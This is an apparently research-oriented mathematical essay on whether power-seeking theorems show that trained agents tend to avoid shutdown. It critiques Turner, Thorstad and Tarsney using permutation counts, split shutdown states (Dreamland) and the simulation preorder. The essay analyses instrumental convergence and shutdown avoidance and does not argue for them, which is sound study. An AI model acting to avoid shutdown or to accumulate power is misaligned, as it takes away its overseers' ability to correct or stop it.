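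The theorem has a corollary for any single state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent could instead stay forever in another state, it tends not to end up in the first. Shutdown is usually modelled as such a state. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. For most reward functions, in the technical sense of "most", it is better not to die immediately, although few of these functions resemble the game's real score. The corollary doesn't imply that agents avoid passing through a state. A robot may cross the middle of a room even if it tends not to stay there. But it can't pass through shutdown, so to end up elsewhere, it must avoid shutdown altogether.

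Turner and colleagues end by asking whether a million suitable swaps would imply a stronger tendency than one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) answers this by counting many copies at once, and also covers agents that don't choose optimally. Suppose an agent can settle in shutdown or in any of n rooms, and no two rewards are equal. Swapping shutdown's reward with each room's in turn, as in Krakovna and Kramar's count for trained agents, shows that at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in every such orbit favour avoiding shutdown.

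### What the dominance axiom becomes

If "contains" means "contains a copy", the dominance axiom no longer rests on an advantage for every goal, only on a majority or a draw among the permutations of each goal. The definition therefore fails the second of the four tests, but it ranks pairs of states that ordinary containment of visit distributions cannot. It also has trouble with the last two tests, because slightly uneven noise can spoil a match and a vast network of trivial states such as Dreamland can contain copies of almost anything.

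The new axiom also excludes many measures that satisfied the old one. The garden and the cellar each contain a copy of the other, so the weak form requires them to have equal power. But "the highest probability of reaching the garden" gives the garden 1 and the cellar 0. This measure respects ordinary containment of lotteries but breaks the new axiom because it depends on which room is the garden.

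POWER satisfies the new weak axiom if the distribution of reward functions is symmetric, meaning that permuting the states leaves it unchanged. Step 2 of the proof shows that POWER(s) under the relabelled distribution is at least POWER(s′) under the original, and symmetry makes the two distributions the same. Step 3 is therefore unnecessary, so the relabelling can be a rotation as well as a swap. For example, the three lifts all have the same POWER under any symmetric distribution.

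Whether this symmetry is reasonable depends on what the measure is for. Tarsney defends it for predicting an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals, because power should then not depend on which outcomes the agent can bring about. But a resident who wants to sit in the garden has no reason to accept that being locked in the cellar is just as good.

### Copies of copies

"Contains a copy" is not transitive, though we would normally expect a ranking by power to be. The green lift contains a copy of the red one, and the blue lift contains a copy of the green one, each by a single swap. But the blue lift contains no copy of the red one, because two swaps in a row can make a rotation, which is not a single swap.

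The "for most" relation isn't transitive either. For the goal of being in one particular room, red and green tie at one each, and so do green and blue. If the relation were transitive, blue would at least tie with red, but red leads blue two to one.

Allowing every permutation would make containment transitive, since one permutation followed by another is itself a permutation. But the guarantee about most goals would be lost, because it fails for rotations. Allowing every permutation therefore suits someone who only wants to constrain a symmetric average such as POWER, while someone who wants to count the goals that favour each state has to keep to swaps and compare states two at a time.

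Turner and colleagues warn that comparing states two at a time can mislead even when all the comparisons point the same way. The table again uses the ten goals that reward two of the five states.

| Comparison | First has more POWER | Second has more | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and L1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| L1 and shutdown | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| R1 and shutdown | 5 | 2 | 3 |

These counts suggest the order R1, L1, shutdown, but only two of the ten goals rank the three states strictly in that order. Those two goals reward L2 together with either R1 or R2. The majorities for the separate comparisons consist largely of different goals.

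### Permuted inclusion

Tarsney defines a similar relation for decision trees. A tree t offers at least as much power as t′ by *permuted inclusion* if some permutation of the outcomes turns L(t′), the lotteries available in t′, into a subset of L(t). If the subset is proper, t offers strictly more power. His Proposition 3 states that under permuted inclusion, a random agent offered both trees is at least as likely to choose t as t′, but that even strict permuted inclusion doesn't make t the more likely choice.

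The claim that t is at least as likely is true for swaps but not for all permutations. The proof assumes that a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its permuted version as the other way round. For a swap, this follows from the symmetry of the agent's utilities, because swapping the outcomes exchanges the two sets. Rotating the outcomes turns the red lift's lottery into the blue one's, but turns the blue one's into a new lottery, (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), rather than back into the red one's.

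The lifts are a counterexample to the proposition. An agent prefers red to blue when the average utility of A and B exceeds the utility of Z. A hard-to-please agent, which values only one outcome, prefers red two-thirds of the time. An easily pleased agent, which dislikes only one, prefers red one-third of the time. Tarsney's conditions allow almost all agents to be hard to please, or almost all to be easily pleased. Permuted inclusion ranks the two lifts as equal, so the proposition implies that they are always equally likely to be chosen, but which lift is more likely depends on which kind of agent is more common.

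His Proposition 4 needs the same restriction to swaps. Under this proposition, a random agent is more likely to choose t if a permuted copy of L(t′) lies in the interior of L(t). Even if the blue lift has a few extra buttons, each shifting its probabilities slightly, so that its original lottery lies in the interior of the new set, hard-to-please agents still choose the red lift about two-thirds of the time.

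Tarsney's own counterexample for strict permuted inclusion uses only a swap. Going up gives the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) over A, B and Z. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), or any mixture of them. Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into one of the lower two, so the lower set properly contains a copy of the upper one. But an agent that prefers A to B goes up, and one that prefers B to A goes down. Random agents split evenly because the extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

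Those agents do gain from having the extra option. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best expected utility averages 0.5 for going up and about 0.53 for going down. So an extra option can raise a state's average value without making anyone more likely to choose it. The strict clause of Proposition 6.6 concerns averages, so the example doesn't contradict it.

It does contradict the strict clause of Theorem 6.13, which concerns choices. Under that clause, if D has a non-dominated member outside the copy of D′, then in some orbit D must contain an optimal lottery more often than D′ does. Let D contain the two lower lotteries and D′ the upper one, where each lottery gives the long-run shares of time spent in the three rooms. The lottery (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) is non-dominated and lies outside the copy. Yet D contains an optimal lottery exactly when B's reward is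 at least A's, and D′ does exactly when A's is at least B's. Swapping the two rewards turns each case into the other, so D and D′ are tied in every orbit.

The theorem relies on a lemma that wrongly assumes that a future which is sometimes strictly the best must raise the probability that its group contains an optimal one. It doesn't if another member of the group already beats the alternative in all those cases. The conclusion about shutdown still holds. If the agent could stay permanently in any of three states, and rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is optimal with probability at most 1/3.

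Discounting can also break the tie, because the rewards an agent collects on the way then matter. Suppose going up and going down each take the agent through a separate one-step corridor. An agent might prefer the upper corridor but slightly prefer B to A. If only (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) is available below, it might still go up. The extra lottery doubles its long-run gain from going down, which may change its choice. If all rewards are independent and uniform and γ is 0.9, about 54% of agents go down. As γ approaches 1, the corridors matter less and the share returns to 50%.

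### Particular agents

Counting futures and goals this way can misrepresent what a particular agent can or will do. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem of ability with an agent that has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. In one state, half the actions lead to one final outcome and half to another. A second state has three final outcomes, but two of them each require one specific action, and all the other actions lead to the third. The second state contains a copy of the first. Yet an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two special actions, so in practice it has two outcomes in the first state and only one in the second. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER that uses the policies the agent knows instead of the best possible ones.

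In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects with the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2 each, R1 and R2 at 1 each, and the fork and the entrances at 0. This agent wants to shut down. Most permutations of its values favour something else, and only 321 of the 1,680 distinct ones (19%) make shutdown the uniquely best long-run outcome. But the agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them, so the count is weak evidence of what it will do.

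A defender could reply that the agent was lucky, and that slightly different training would probably have given it one of the other 81%. Thorstad answers with a human example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who likes robbery and hates helping, but he could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make it much more likely that he would have grown up wanting to commit one.

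How far this weakens the theorems depends on how unequal the probabilities are. Suppose s contains a copy of s′, and no goal that favours s′ is more than k times as likely as its swapped partner. By the pairing in Proposition 6.6, among the goals that favour one state or the other, those favouring s have a total probability of at least 1/(1 + k), which is 50% when k is 1 and 10% when k is 9. If there are n copies, and the same limit holds for each of the n swaps, the bound becomes n/(n + k). Many copies can therefore make up for moderately unequal probabilities, but the three copies in Thorstad's example help little, because k might be a million.

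The theorems give no estimate of k. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Whether it is hard depends on how training shapes an agent's goals, which their model leaves out.

The objection is weaker against relabelling as a way of comparing what two states offer. R1 has a kind of future that L1 lacks, whatever an agent wants. But anyone who knows something about the agent's goals has no reason to give all permutations of those goals equal weight. Under unequal weights, L1 can have more POWER than R1 even though R1's futures contain a copy of L1's, as in the extreme case of an agent that cares only about being in L1.

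## Describing the same environment with more or fewer states

The last of the four tests is whether a ranking stays the same when the same environment is described differently. A modeller can usually split one state into several or merge several into one. Definitions based on relabelling are especially sensitive to this choice.

### One off state or three

Suppose a robot in a lobby can go to a switch panel or to a study. At the panel, it can only press the off switch, which shuts it down permanently. In the study, it can settle permanently at the window or at the desk. With γ = 0.9, the panel's only visit distribution has 1 visit to the panel and 9 to "off". The study has two visit distributions, each with 1 visit to the study and 9 to either the window or the desk. If we swap the panel with the study and "off" with the window, the panel's visit distribution becomes one of the study's. The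 study therefore contains a copy of the panel, and the same swap works at every discount rate. The strict form of the dominance axiom gives the study more power.

Now suppose the panel has three off switches that all cut the same power supply, and the modeller records which one the robot pressed. "Off" becomes three states, off-1, off-2 and off-3, so the panel has three visit distributions. If we swap the panel with the study, the window with off-1 and the desk with off-2, the study's two visit distributions become two of the panel's three. The panel now contains a copy of the study, and the strict form gives the panel more power. Yet all three switches shut the robot down in the same way, and nobody has a reason to care which one it pressed.

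Comparisons based on averages over independent rewards also reverse. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the study's POWER is 2/3 under both descriptions, while the panel's POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4. For a robot in the lobby that maximises its long-run average reward, the probability that shutting down is best rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

Ordinary containment of lotteries or visit distributions can't reverse like this. Merging states adds their entries, so if s offers every lottery that s′ offers under the detailed description, it still does after the merger. But extra detail can turn a tie into a strict ranking. For example, a panel with three switches offers the same as a panel with one if "off" is a single state, but strictly more if the model records which switch was used. Extra detail can also destroy a ranking. If the model has separate states for a garden where the robot began and a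 garden it entered from the hall, the hall's lotteries no longer include the garden's.

When states are ranked by their best chances of reaching other states, merging two of those other states can reverse the ranking. Suppose a robot at the north gate can go straight to Z or aim for either A or B, reaching its target 60% of the time and otherwise landing in Z. At the south gate, it can go straight to Z or take a path that leads to A or B with equal probability. The best chances of reaching A, B and Z are 0.6, 0.6 and 1 from the north gate and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from the south gate, so the north gate ranks higher. If A and B are two names for the same place, the best chance of reaching it is 0.6 from the north gate and 1 from the south gate, so the south gate ranks higher.

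### Dreamland

The published form of the split shutdown example is Thorstad's Dreamland problem, from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. At the fork with regions on the left and right, it replaces shutdown with Dreamland, an inescapable network of trivial states where each state leads to every other in one step. If the agent can also stay in each state, three states are enough for Dreamland to contain a copy of either region. For most reward functions, entering Dreamland is then optimal at least as often as going left, and at least as often as going right.

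The agent is more likely to end up in a larger Dreamland than in the two regions combined. Suppose rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward. The average reward in either region can't exceed the highest reward among L1, L2, R1 and R2, so the agent ends up in a Dreamland of n states with probability at least n/(n + 4). With 36 states, this probability is at least 90%.

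Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for anyone who uses the power-seeking theorems to argue that AI agents will resist shutdown. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because designers could teach agents about Dreamland and let them go there to count sheep. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and value Dreamland's states equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If an agent is no more attracted to a huge network of states than to a single shutdown state, then we learn little about its behaviour from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

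The reply works even if the duplicates differ slightly. Suppose all of Dreamland's rewards lie within 0.01 of one another, and the lowest is uniform between 0 and 1. No matter how many states Dreamland has, its chance of containing a better state than one alternative with an independent uniform reward rises from 50% to at most about 51%. The theorem's count of permutations doesn't reflect this, because it gives equal weight to goals that move these nearly equal rewards to states across the rest of the world and assign the sheep-counting states very different ones.

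A defender of the theorems can count outcomes instead of states. Shutdown is then one outcome, however many states represent it, and the rest of the world contains as many outcomes as there are differences an agent might care about. This count may still favour staying alive, but the state graph alone no longer determines it, so the defender has to say which differences matter.

### Recording every past action

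Turner quotes another version of the objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. In this version, a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and a modeller includes the blog's contents in the state. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state. If the same number of actions is always available and their results are certain, the state graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every state. The critic concludes that all states have equal POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

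Suppose a robot at a desk has two actions, L and R. L keeps it at the desk, and R shuts it down. Once it is off, neither action does anything. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 at the desk and 1/2 when off. If the state includes a log of past actions, the robot's first move leads to "desk, L" or "off, R". From "off, R", the next state is "off, RL" or "off, RR", although nothing in the room has changed. The tree below "off, R" now has the same shape as the tree below "desk, L", so each state's futures contain a copy of the other's, and the two states have equal POWER.

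The equality is exact if the tree is endless or the two states are equally far from its end. It fails for states at different depths of a finite tree whose end states lead back to themselves. With two branches at each point and uniform rewards, an end state has a POWER of 1/2 and a state one step earlier has 2/3, matching the values Turner and colleagues calculate for a state with one lasting option and a state with two. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of a state m steps from the end approaches 2^m/(2^m + 1), which is 0.8 for m = 2 and about 0.999 for m = 10. In such a tree, POWER depends only on how many steps are left. An endless tree has infinitely many states, so Turner and colleagues' theorems don't cover it.

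The example also depends on logging actions that do nothing. If the log stops at shutdown, "off, R" has only one future, and its POWER stays at 1/2. Still, unrolled models aren't always contrived. For example, a chatbot whose input is the whole conversation so far has a record of everything it has written. If it can keep adding messages after the customer closes the window, the conversation never reaches a final state.

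Ordinary containment fails differently on the unrolled tree, where two states on separate branches have no future states in common, so neither contains the other. Long-run shares can rank a state only against its own descendants, so they can't rank the results of two different actions. Gallow's "grand world" decisions, where no outcome can follow from two different acts, have the same structure.

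Both problems disappear if rewards depend only on whether the robot is at the desk or off, not on the log. POWER then returns to 2/3 and 1/2. Giving each state an independent reward makes the log matter as much as everything else. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible logs, each with its own unrelated reward, whereas the original model had only two rewards.

### Is the model a matter of choice?

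Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective modelling decisions, but now rejects this. An agent receives observations in one encoding, such as the set of possible game screens, and sends actions in another, such as numbers that stand for button presses. If its next observation depends only on the current observation and action, these two encodings and the environment's dynamics fix the MDP. Turner therefore holds that describing Pac-Man's "game over" state as five googolplex states (a googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰) makes a factual claim about the agent's encoding, and a false one. If the claim were true, designers could in theory write reward functions that distinguish all these endings, and optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately. So for states that the agent can tell apart, Turner accepts the first side of Thorstad's dilemma.

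Commenters on the post replied that the encoding is itself a modelling choice. Someone could describe Pac-Man with only three states: the start, death and survival. Death and survival would then contain copies of each other, and staying alive would offer no extra options. An agent with such a crude encoding would play badly, which is a reason to add detail. Wanting a simple model is a reason to leave detail out, and neither reason determines a single encoding.

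Turner's answer is good for predicting what a particular agent will do, because that agent has a particular encoding. It is less helpful for measuring how much the agent can do. A sharper camera may split a robot's single observation of an empty corridor into thousands without enabling the robot to do anything new there. And when we want to measure a person's power, we have no designer's specification to consult.

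A description with too few distinctions can also hide a loss of power. Oberman's example of a person who repeatedly chooses between tasks A and B has only one state. Oberman measures the adviser's power by how far its messages can shift the visit distribution from the one the person would produce alone. If visit distributions recorded only states, that shift would be zero even when the adviser dictated every choice. Oberman avoids this by recording the action along with the state.

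### Which states are the same outcome?

The table applies three sets of outcome labels to the panel and the study. States with the same label count as the same outcome. POWER here averages over goals, with each outcome's reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

| Outcomes that count as different | Outcomes from panel | Outcomes from study | POWER of panel | POWER of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
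| Off, window, desk | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Off-1, off-2, off-3, window, desk | 3 | 2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Off, in the study | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The robot's abilities are the same in every row. The labels alone decide whether the study ranks higher, ranks lower or ties.

Every definition of containment relies on some such labels, even if only implicitly. At one extreme, each state is unique, as in Oberman's order, since its goals include those that reward only a single state. At the other extreme, any state can stand in for any other, as in "contains a copy".

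Two outcomes can be interchangeable without being the same outcome. If the garden and the cellar are interchangeable, access to either one counts for as much as access to the other, but access to both counts for more. If off-1 and off-2 are the same outcome, access to both counts for no more than access to one. The split shutdown example goes wrong because the definition treats three names for one outcome as three interchangeable outcomes.

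Tarsney's framework also depends on how finely outcomes are divided, because the utilities of his random agents are symmetric between outcomes. Splitting one outcome into three therefore changes what a random agent tends to choose. Permuted inclusion requires this symmetry, but the proof for ordinary inclusion doesn't use it.

We can justify a set of labels by starting from the class of goals under consideration. Two states are the same outcome if every goal in the class gives them the same reward. If the class includes all reward functions, every state is a separate outcome, but if no goal in the class distinguishes which switch the robot pressed, the three off states are one outcome. The class also limits which relabellings make sense. Swapping the window with off-1 turns the goal of sitting at the window into the goal of being shut down by the first switch but not by the others. That goal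 distinguishes between the switches, so it is outside the second class, and we learn nothing from the swap about the goals inside that class.

Containment was supposed to avoid assumptions about goals, and using labels to restrict the class of goals adds no assumption about which goals are likely. The labels only determine which differences a goal could depend on. They therefore meet Oberman's requirement that a measure of power be "prior-free", meaning that it uses no probability distribution over reward functions.

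Observations are a more factual basis for merging states, but they are not enough by themselves. A robot may see the same blank wall in two corridors, one leading to the garden and the other to the cellar. Merging the corridors would hide this difference in the robot's options. States that look alike should count as one only if their futures also match. Bisimulation and the simulation preorder make this condition precise.

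For a person's power, the natural choice is to distinguish states that differ in ways people care about. This works well for the off switches, but people disagree about other cases. A modeller who merges two bedrooms into one state because both have a bed may miss that a resident has lost the only one with a view.

When it is unclear whether a difference matters, ordinary containment is a reason to keep it in the description. If s ranks at least as high as s′ in a detailed description, it also does in every coarser description made by merging its states. Under the weak form of the axiom, unnecessary detail therefore can't produce false rankings. It can only remove true ones, though in the unrolled tree it removes nearly all of them. Under "contains a copy", keeping extra detail doesn't protect against false rankings, as the three off switches show.

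## The simulation preorder

To tell whether states that look alike also offer the same options, we have to compare what the agent can do next from each state, what it can do after that, and so on. Computer scientists have a standard way of doing this, which they developed to check whether one program can behave like another.

### A matching game

We begin with a system without chance, which has states, an outcome label on each state, and moves between states. To compare two states s and t with the same label, we put one token on each. In every round, a challenger moves the first token along any available move. A matcher must then move the second token to a state with the same label as the first token's new state, and loses if there is no such move. If the matcher can always avoid losing, whatever the challenger does, t simulates s.

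We can also define this without a game. A relation between states is a simulation if, whenever it relates s to t,

- s and t have the same label, and
- for every move from s to some s′, there is a move from t to some t′ such that the relation also relates s′ to t′.

*The Complexity of Simulation and Matrix Multiplication* (2016) proves that this definition is equivalent to one based on a game. The simulation preorder is the largest relation that meets the two conditions. Every state simulates itself. Unlike "contains a copy", simulation is also transitive, so if u simulates t and t simulates s, then u simulates s.

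Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, used simulation to compare programs while ignoring details such as how they represent their data. In *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, Park derived from simulation a general method for proving that two descriptions of endless behaviour are equivalent. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits Milner and Park with inventing bisimulation, the two-way form of simulation. In the bisimulation game, the challenger may choose either token in each round, and the matcher must reply with the other.

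Two states can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Suppose one foyer leads only to a landing with doors to the garden and the cellar. A second foyer leads either to that landing or to a poorer one, with a door to the garden only. The second foyer can match the first foyer's only move exactly, and the first can match a move to the poorer landing with a move to the better one, so each foyer simulates the other. But in the bisimulation game, the challenger can move from the second foyer to the poorer landing, and the matcher must reply with the better landing. The challenger then switches tokens and enters the cellar, which the matcher cannot do from the poorer landing.

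The poorer landing gives the robot nothing new, so for the dominance axiom it makes sense to treat the foyers as equal, which mutual simulation does but bisimulation doesn't. Bisimulation is more useful for simplifying a model. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) explains that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of a standard logic about probabilities over time, so a modeller can merge them.

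### From checking programs to comparing power

Many definitions of simulation also require matching moves to have the same action name. *Flow Faster* (Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues, 2008), for example, lets an action called α match only another α. This is sensible for a drinks machine, where someone who presses "tea" expects tea. But power depends on what the agent can bring about, whatever its actions are called. If the left door leads to the garden in one house and the right door does in its mirror image, the robot has the same options in both.

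We therefore drop the action names and keep the outcome labels. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* also ignores action names in its definition of bisimulation. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) describes a similar relation, "lax" bisimulation, and points out that ordinary bisimulation metrics, which require actions to match, can't represent an environment's symmetries. If goals depend on actions, as they can in Oberman's model, the label can include the last action.

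We also interpret extra behaviour differently. An engineer wants a specification to simulate the finished program, because then the program can't do anything the specification rules out. Any move the specification can't match may be a fault. But when the agent chooses the moves, an unmatched move is an extra option. The relation is the same, but the state that simulates the other, which is riskier for the engineer, is more powerful for the agent.

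### Matching random moves

If actions have random effects, we also need to know when one distribution over next states matches another. Extending a relation from states to distributions is called lifting.

*An Algorithm for Probabilistic Alternating Simulation* (Zhang and Pang, 2011) gives an example with two distributions. The first gives s₁ and s₂ a probability of 1/2 each, and the second gives t₁, t₂ and t₃ a probability of 1/3 each. Suppose t₁ and t₂ each simulate s₁, t₂ and t₃ each simulate s₂, and there are no other matches. We can then divide the probability among the matching pairs.

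| | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| s₂ | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The numbers in the table form a weight function, a device that Jonsson and Larsen applied to probabilistic processes in 1991. The row sums give the first distribution and the column sums give the second, and a pair has a positive weight only if its second state simulates its first. If t₂ didn't simulate s₂, the second row's 1/2 would all have to go in t₃'s column, which sums to only 1/3, so no weight function would exist.

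*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) uses a condition without weights. A set of states is closed if it includes every state that simulates one of its members. The second distribution must give every closed set at least as much probability as the first does. The set {s₂, t₂, t₃} is closed, and the two distributions give it 1/2 and 2/3. Without the match between s₂ and t₂, the set {s₂, t₃} would be closed, and the second distribution would give it only 1/3.

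In an MDP, t simulates s if they have the same label and, for every action at s, some action or random mix of actions at t leads to a matching distribution. As before, the preorder is the largest relation that meets this condition. The match must be exact, and an error of one in a thousand can break it, so some researchers use directed distances instead.

Segala and Lynch introduced the version with random mixes. Suppose the coin and choice states share a label, and rooms A and B have different labels. Then the choice state simulates the coin state only if the agent may randomise, for the same reason as with sets of lotteries. The coin state never simulates the choice state, because it can't match going to A for certain.

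Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which one state has all the distributions of another plus an even mixture of two of them. If the agent may randomise, each state simulates the other. They point out that randomising makes no difference in an MDP when action names have to match, because each name has only one distribution and there is nothing to mix. Randomising becomes important when the names don't have to match.

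With a weight function, an agent that starts in t can imitate any policy of an agent that starts in s. In the example with five states, suppose the imitator lands in t₂. Half of t₂'s probability is paired with s₁ and half with s₂, so the imitator tosses a fair coin to choose between them and acts as if it were in the chosen state. It remembers the choice and continues the imitation from that state. Every sequence of labels then has the same probability as under the original policy. In *Verification of General Markov Decision Processes by Approximate Similarity Relations*, Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016) use the same idea to turn a policy for a simplified model into a policy for the detailed system.

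### Higher value for every goal based on labels

Suppose a reward function depends only on labels, so that R(s) = r(L(s)), where L(s) is the label of s. *If t simulates s, then V\*(t) ≥ V\*(s) for every such reward function and every discount rate.*

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Let Vₙ(s) be the highest expected discounted reward the agent can collect from its first n states, starting with s.

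1. For n = 0, the agent collects nothing from any state, so V₀(t) = V₀(s).
2. Now suppose that Vₙ(y) ≥ Vₙ(x) whenever y simulates x. Take the best action at s when the agent can collect n + 1 rewards, and let μ be its distribution over next states. Because t simulates s, some mix of actions at t has a distribution ν that matches μ, with a weight function w.
3. The weights are positive only where y simulates x. Therefore Σ μ(x)Vₙ(x) = Σ w(x, y)Vₙ(x) ≤ Σ w(x, y)Vₙ(y) = Σ ν(y)Vₙ(y), so what follows the first step is worth at least as much from t as from s.
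4. The best single action at t is at least as good as the mix. Since s and t have the same label, they also give the same immediate reward. So Vₙ₊₁(t) ≥ Vₙ₊₁(s).
5. As n grows, Vₙ approaches V\*, because discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible.

The weak form of the dominance axiom is therefore sound for goals that depend only on labels, and any weighted average of optimal values over such goals satisfies it. In *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes* (2008), Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues prove a similar inequality for the best probability of success. *Abstraction-Refinement Based Optimal Control with Regular Objectives* (2015) uses a simulation-style order between whole control systems to put an upper bound on the lowest cost of achieving an objective.

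The proof assumes that every state has at least one action. A dead end, meaning a state with no actions, has no moves to match, so every state with the same label simulates it. Suppose s is a dead end, while an agent in t has to move to a pit where it gets a reward of −1 per step forever. If s and t both have reward 0 and γ is 0.9, s is worth 0 and t is worth −9, even though t simulates s.

This problem arises only with negative rewards. *Real-Reward Testing for Probabilistic Processes* (Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues, 2011) studies tests with both positive and negative rewards. For processes with finitely many states and transitions and no endless internal activity, it shows that the right relation is failure simulation, which also requires that t be able to refuse whatever s can refuse, including by stopping. In an MDP, we can avoid the problem by giving every dead end an action that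 leads back to itself. The pit then doesn't match s, because an agent in t can't keep the same label forever.

The theorem also requires the starting states to share a label. If the hall and the garden have different labels, neither simulates the other, even though the hall offers a wider choice of final rooms. We can fix this as we did for visit distributions, by ignoring the starting state and checking only whether t can match every first move of s. A robot in the hall can match "stay in the garden" by entering the garden, so the hall ranks above the garden. Steps 2 to 4 of the proof show that the best value from the next step onwards is at least as high from the hall as from the garden.

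### What the labels do

If every state has its own label, each state simulates only itself, so no two states are ranked. Oberman's order fails in the same way when it compares states of one MDP. If all states have the same label and there are no dead ends, every state simulates every other, because any action is an acceptable reply. Every goal based on labels then gives the same reward everywhere, so these ties are correct but useless for comparing states.

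If t simulates s under detailed labels, it still does after some of those labels are merged. Merging can also add matches, so a strict ranking may become a tie. Ordinary containment has the same property.

Splitting a state into copies doesn't change which states simulate which, as long as every copy keeps the original label. Suppose the switch panel and the study have the same label, and the study has an off switch as well as the window and the desk. The study simulates the panel but not vice versa, however many off switches the panel has. Under "contains a copy", the panel would rank above the study if it had just four off switches modelled as separate states. Similarly, a Dreamland whose states all have the label "off" is equivalent to a single shutdown state. A log of past actions makes no difference if the labels record only whether the robot is at the desk or off.

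### Choosing early or late

Suppose a robot is going to room B or room C. From the early state, it enters one of two corridors, one leading only to B and the other only to C. From the late state, it enters a single corridor that leads to both rooms. The early and late states have the same label, and so do all three corridors.

The late state simulates the early one. When the challenger enters either of the early state's corridors, the matcher enters the late state's shared corridor, from which the robot can still go to whichever room the challenger chooses. The early state doesn't simulate the late one, because whichever corridor the matcher enters, the challenger can go from the shared corridor to the other room. Picking a corridor at random doesn't help, because each corridor the matcher might pick would have to match the shared one.

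Yet the two states offer the same distributions over sequences of labels. From either state, the robot passes through a corridor and then reaches B with whatever probability its policy sets, from 0 to 1, so every goal based on labels has the same optimal value from both. Simulation is therefore finer than containment of label distributions. The strict form of the axiom assigns more power to the late state, although no fixed goal in the model has a higher optimal value from there.

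The difference matters if information arrives, or the goal changes, while the robot is in the corridor. Suppose its owner calls then and asks for B or C, each with probability 1/2. A robot that started in the late state can always comply, but one that started in the early state will be in the wrong corridor half the time. Kreps's diner, who might want fish tomorrow, has the same reason to keep a choice open. If the goal is fixed at the start and no information can arrive on the way, the late state's advantage has no practical value.

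If the model includes what the robot learns along the way, some coarser comparisons also distinguish the two states. Suppose the rooms are a garden and a cellar, and the robot learns in the corridor whether it is sunny or rainy, each with probability 1/2. A robot that chooses late can go to the garden when it is sunny and the cellar when it rains. A robot that chooses before it knows the weather can't reliably do this, so the two states offer different distributions over sequences of labels.

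Expected visits to each label still don't distinguish the two states. A robot that picks its room by a coin toss at the start makes the same expected number of visits to "sun", "rain", "garden" and "cellar" as one that chooses later. The late choice increases the value of a discounted reward function only if the labels separate, say, "garden in the sun" from "garden in the rain".

McIver, Rabehaja and Struth (2013), in *Probabilistic Concurrent Kleene Algebra*, express the advantage of late choice as an algebraic law:

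x·y + x·z ≤ x·(y + z).

Here x may be a random step, + is a choice, and ≤ means "is simulated by". On the left, the agent chooses between y and z before x happens, while on the right it chooses afterwards and can use the result of x.

### Learning early or late

The timing of chance events also affects simulation, even if the agent has no choices. Suppose that in one state, a coin toss decides which of two corridors the robot enters, one leading only to room B and the other only to room C. In another state, the robot enters a single corridor, and a coin toss there decides between B and C. Both states lead to the same sequences of labels with the same probabilities, but neither simulates the other. The corridor that leads only to B can't match the undecided corridor's chance of reaching C, and the undecided corridor can't match the certainty of reaching B.

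The 2008 paper by Deng and colleagues uses a coarser relation, in which a distribution over states can match a single state. An even mixture of the two decided corridors matches the open one, because both give an even chance of B or C at the next step. The early toss therefore simulates the late toss. The reverse still fails, because the open corridor doesn't match the corridor that leads only to B. McIver and colleagues show that this relation is equivalent to Segala's forward simulation. By the same induction, the theorem about optimal values still holds if we compare Vₙ(s) with the average of Vₙ over the matching distribution.

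Ranking the early toss higher is justified if the robot can act on what it learns. In the corridor, a robot that can bet on which room comes next will always win if the toss comes early, but only half the time if it comes late. Being able to make choices late is also an advantage.

Deng and colleagues make this idea exact with tests. A test is a second process that runs alongside the first and takes part in its visible actions. It can toss coins, make requests and declare success. In may-testing, a process Q ranks at least as high as P if, in every test, Q's best chance of success is at least as high as P's. For processes that always stop after finitely many steps, they prove that this ranking is the same as their simulation preorder. So if Q doesn't simulate P, some test gives P a better chance of success, which supports the strict form of the axiom. In the case of early and late choice,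 the test is the owner's call, and the best chance is 1/2 for early choice and 1 for late choice.

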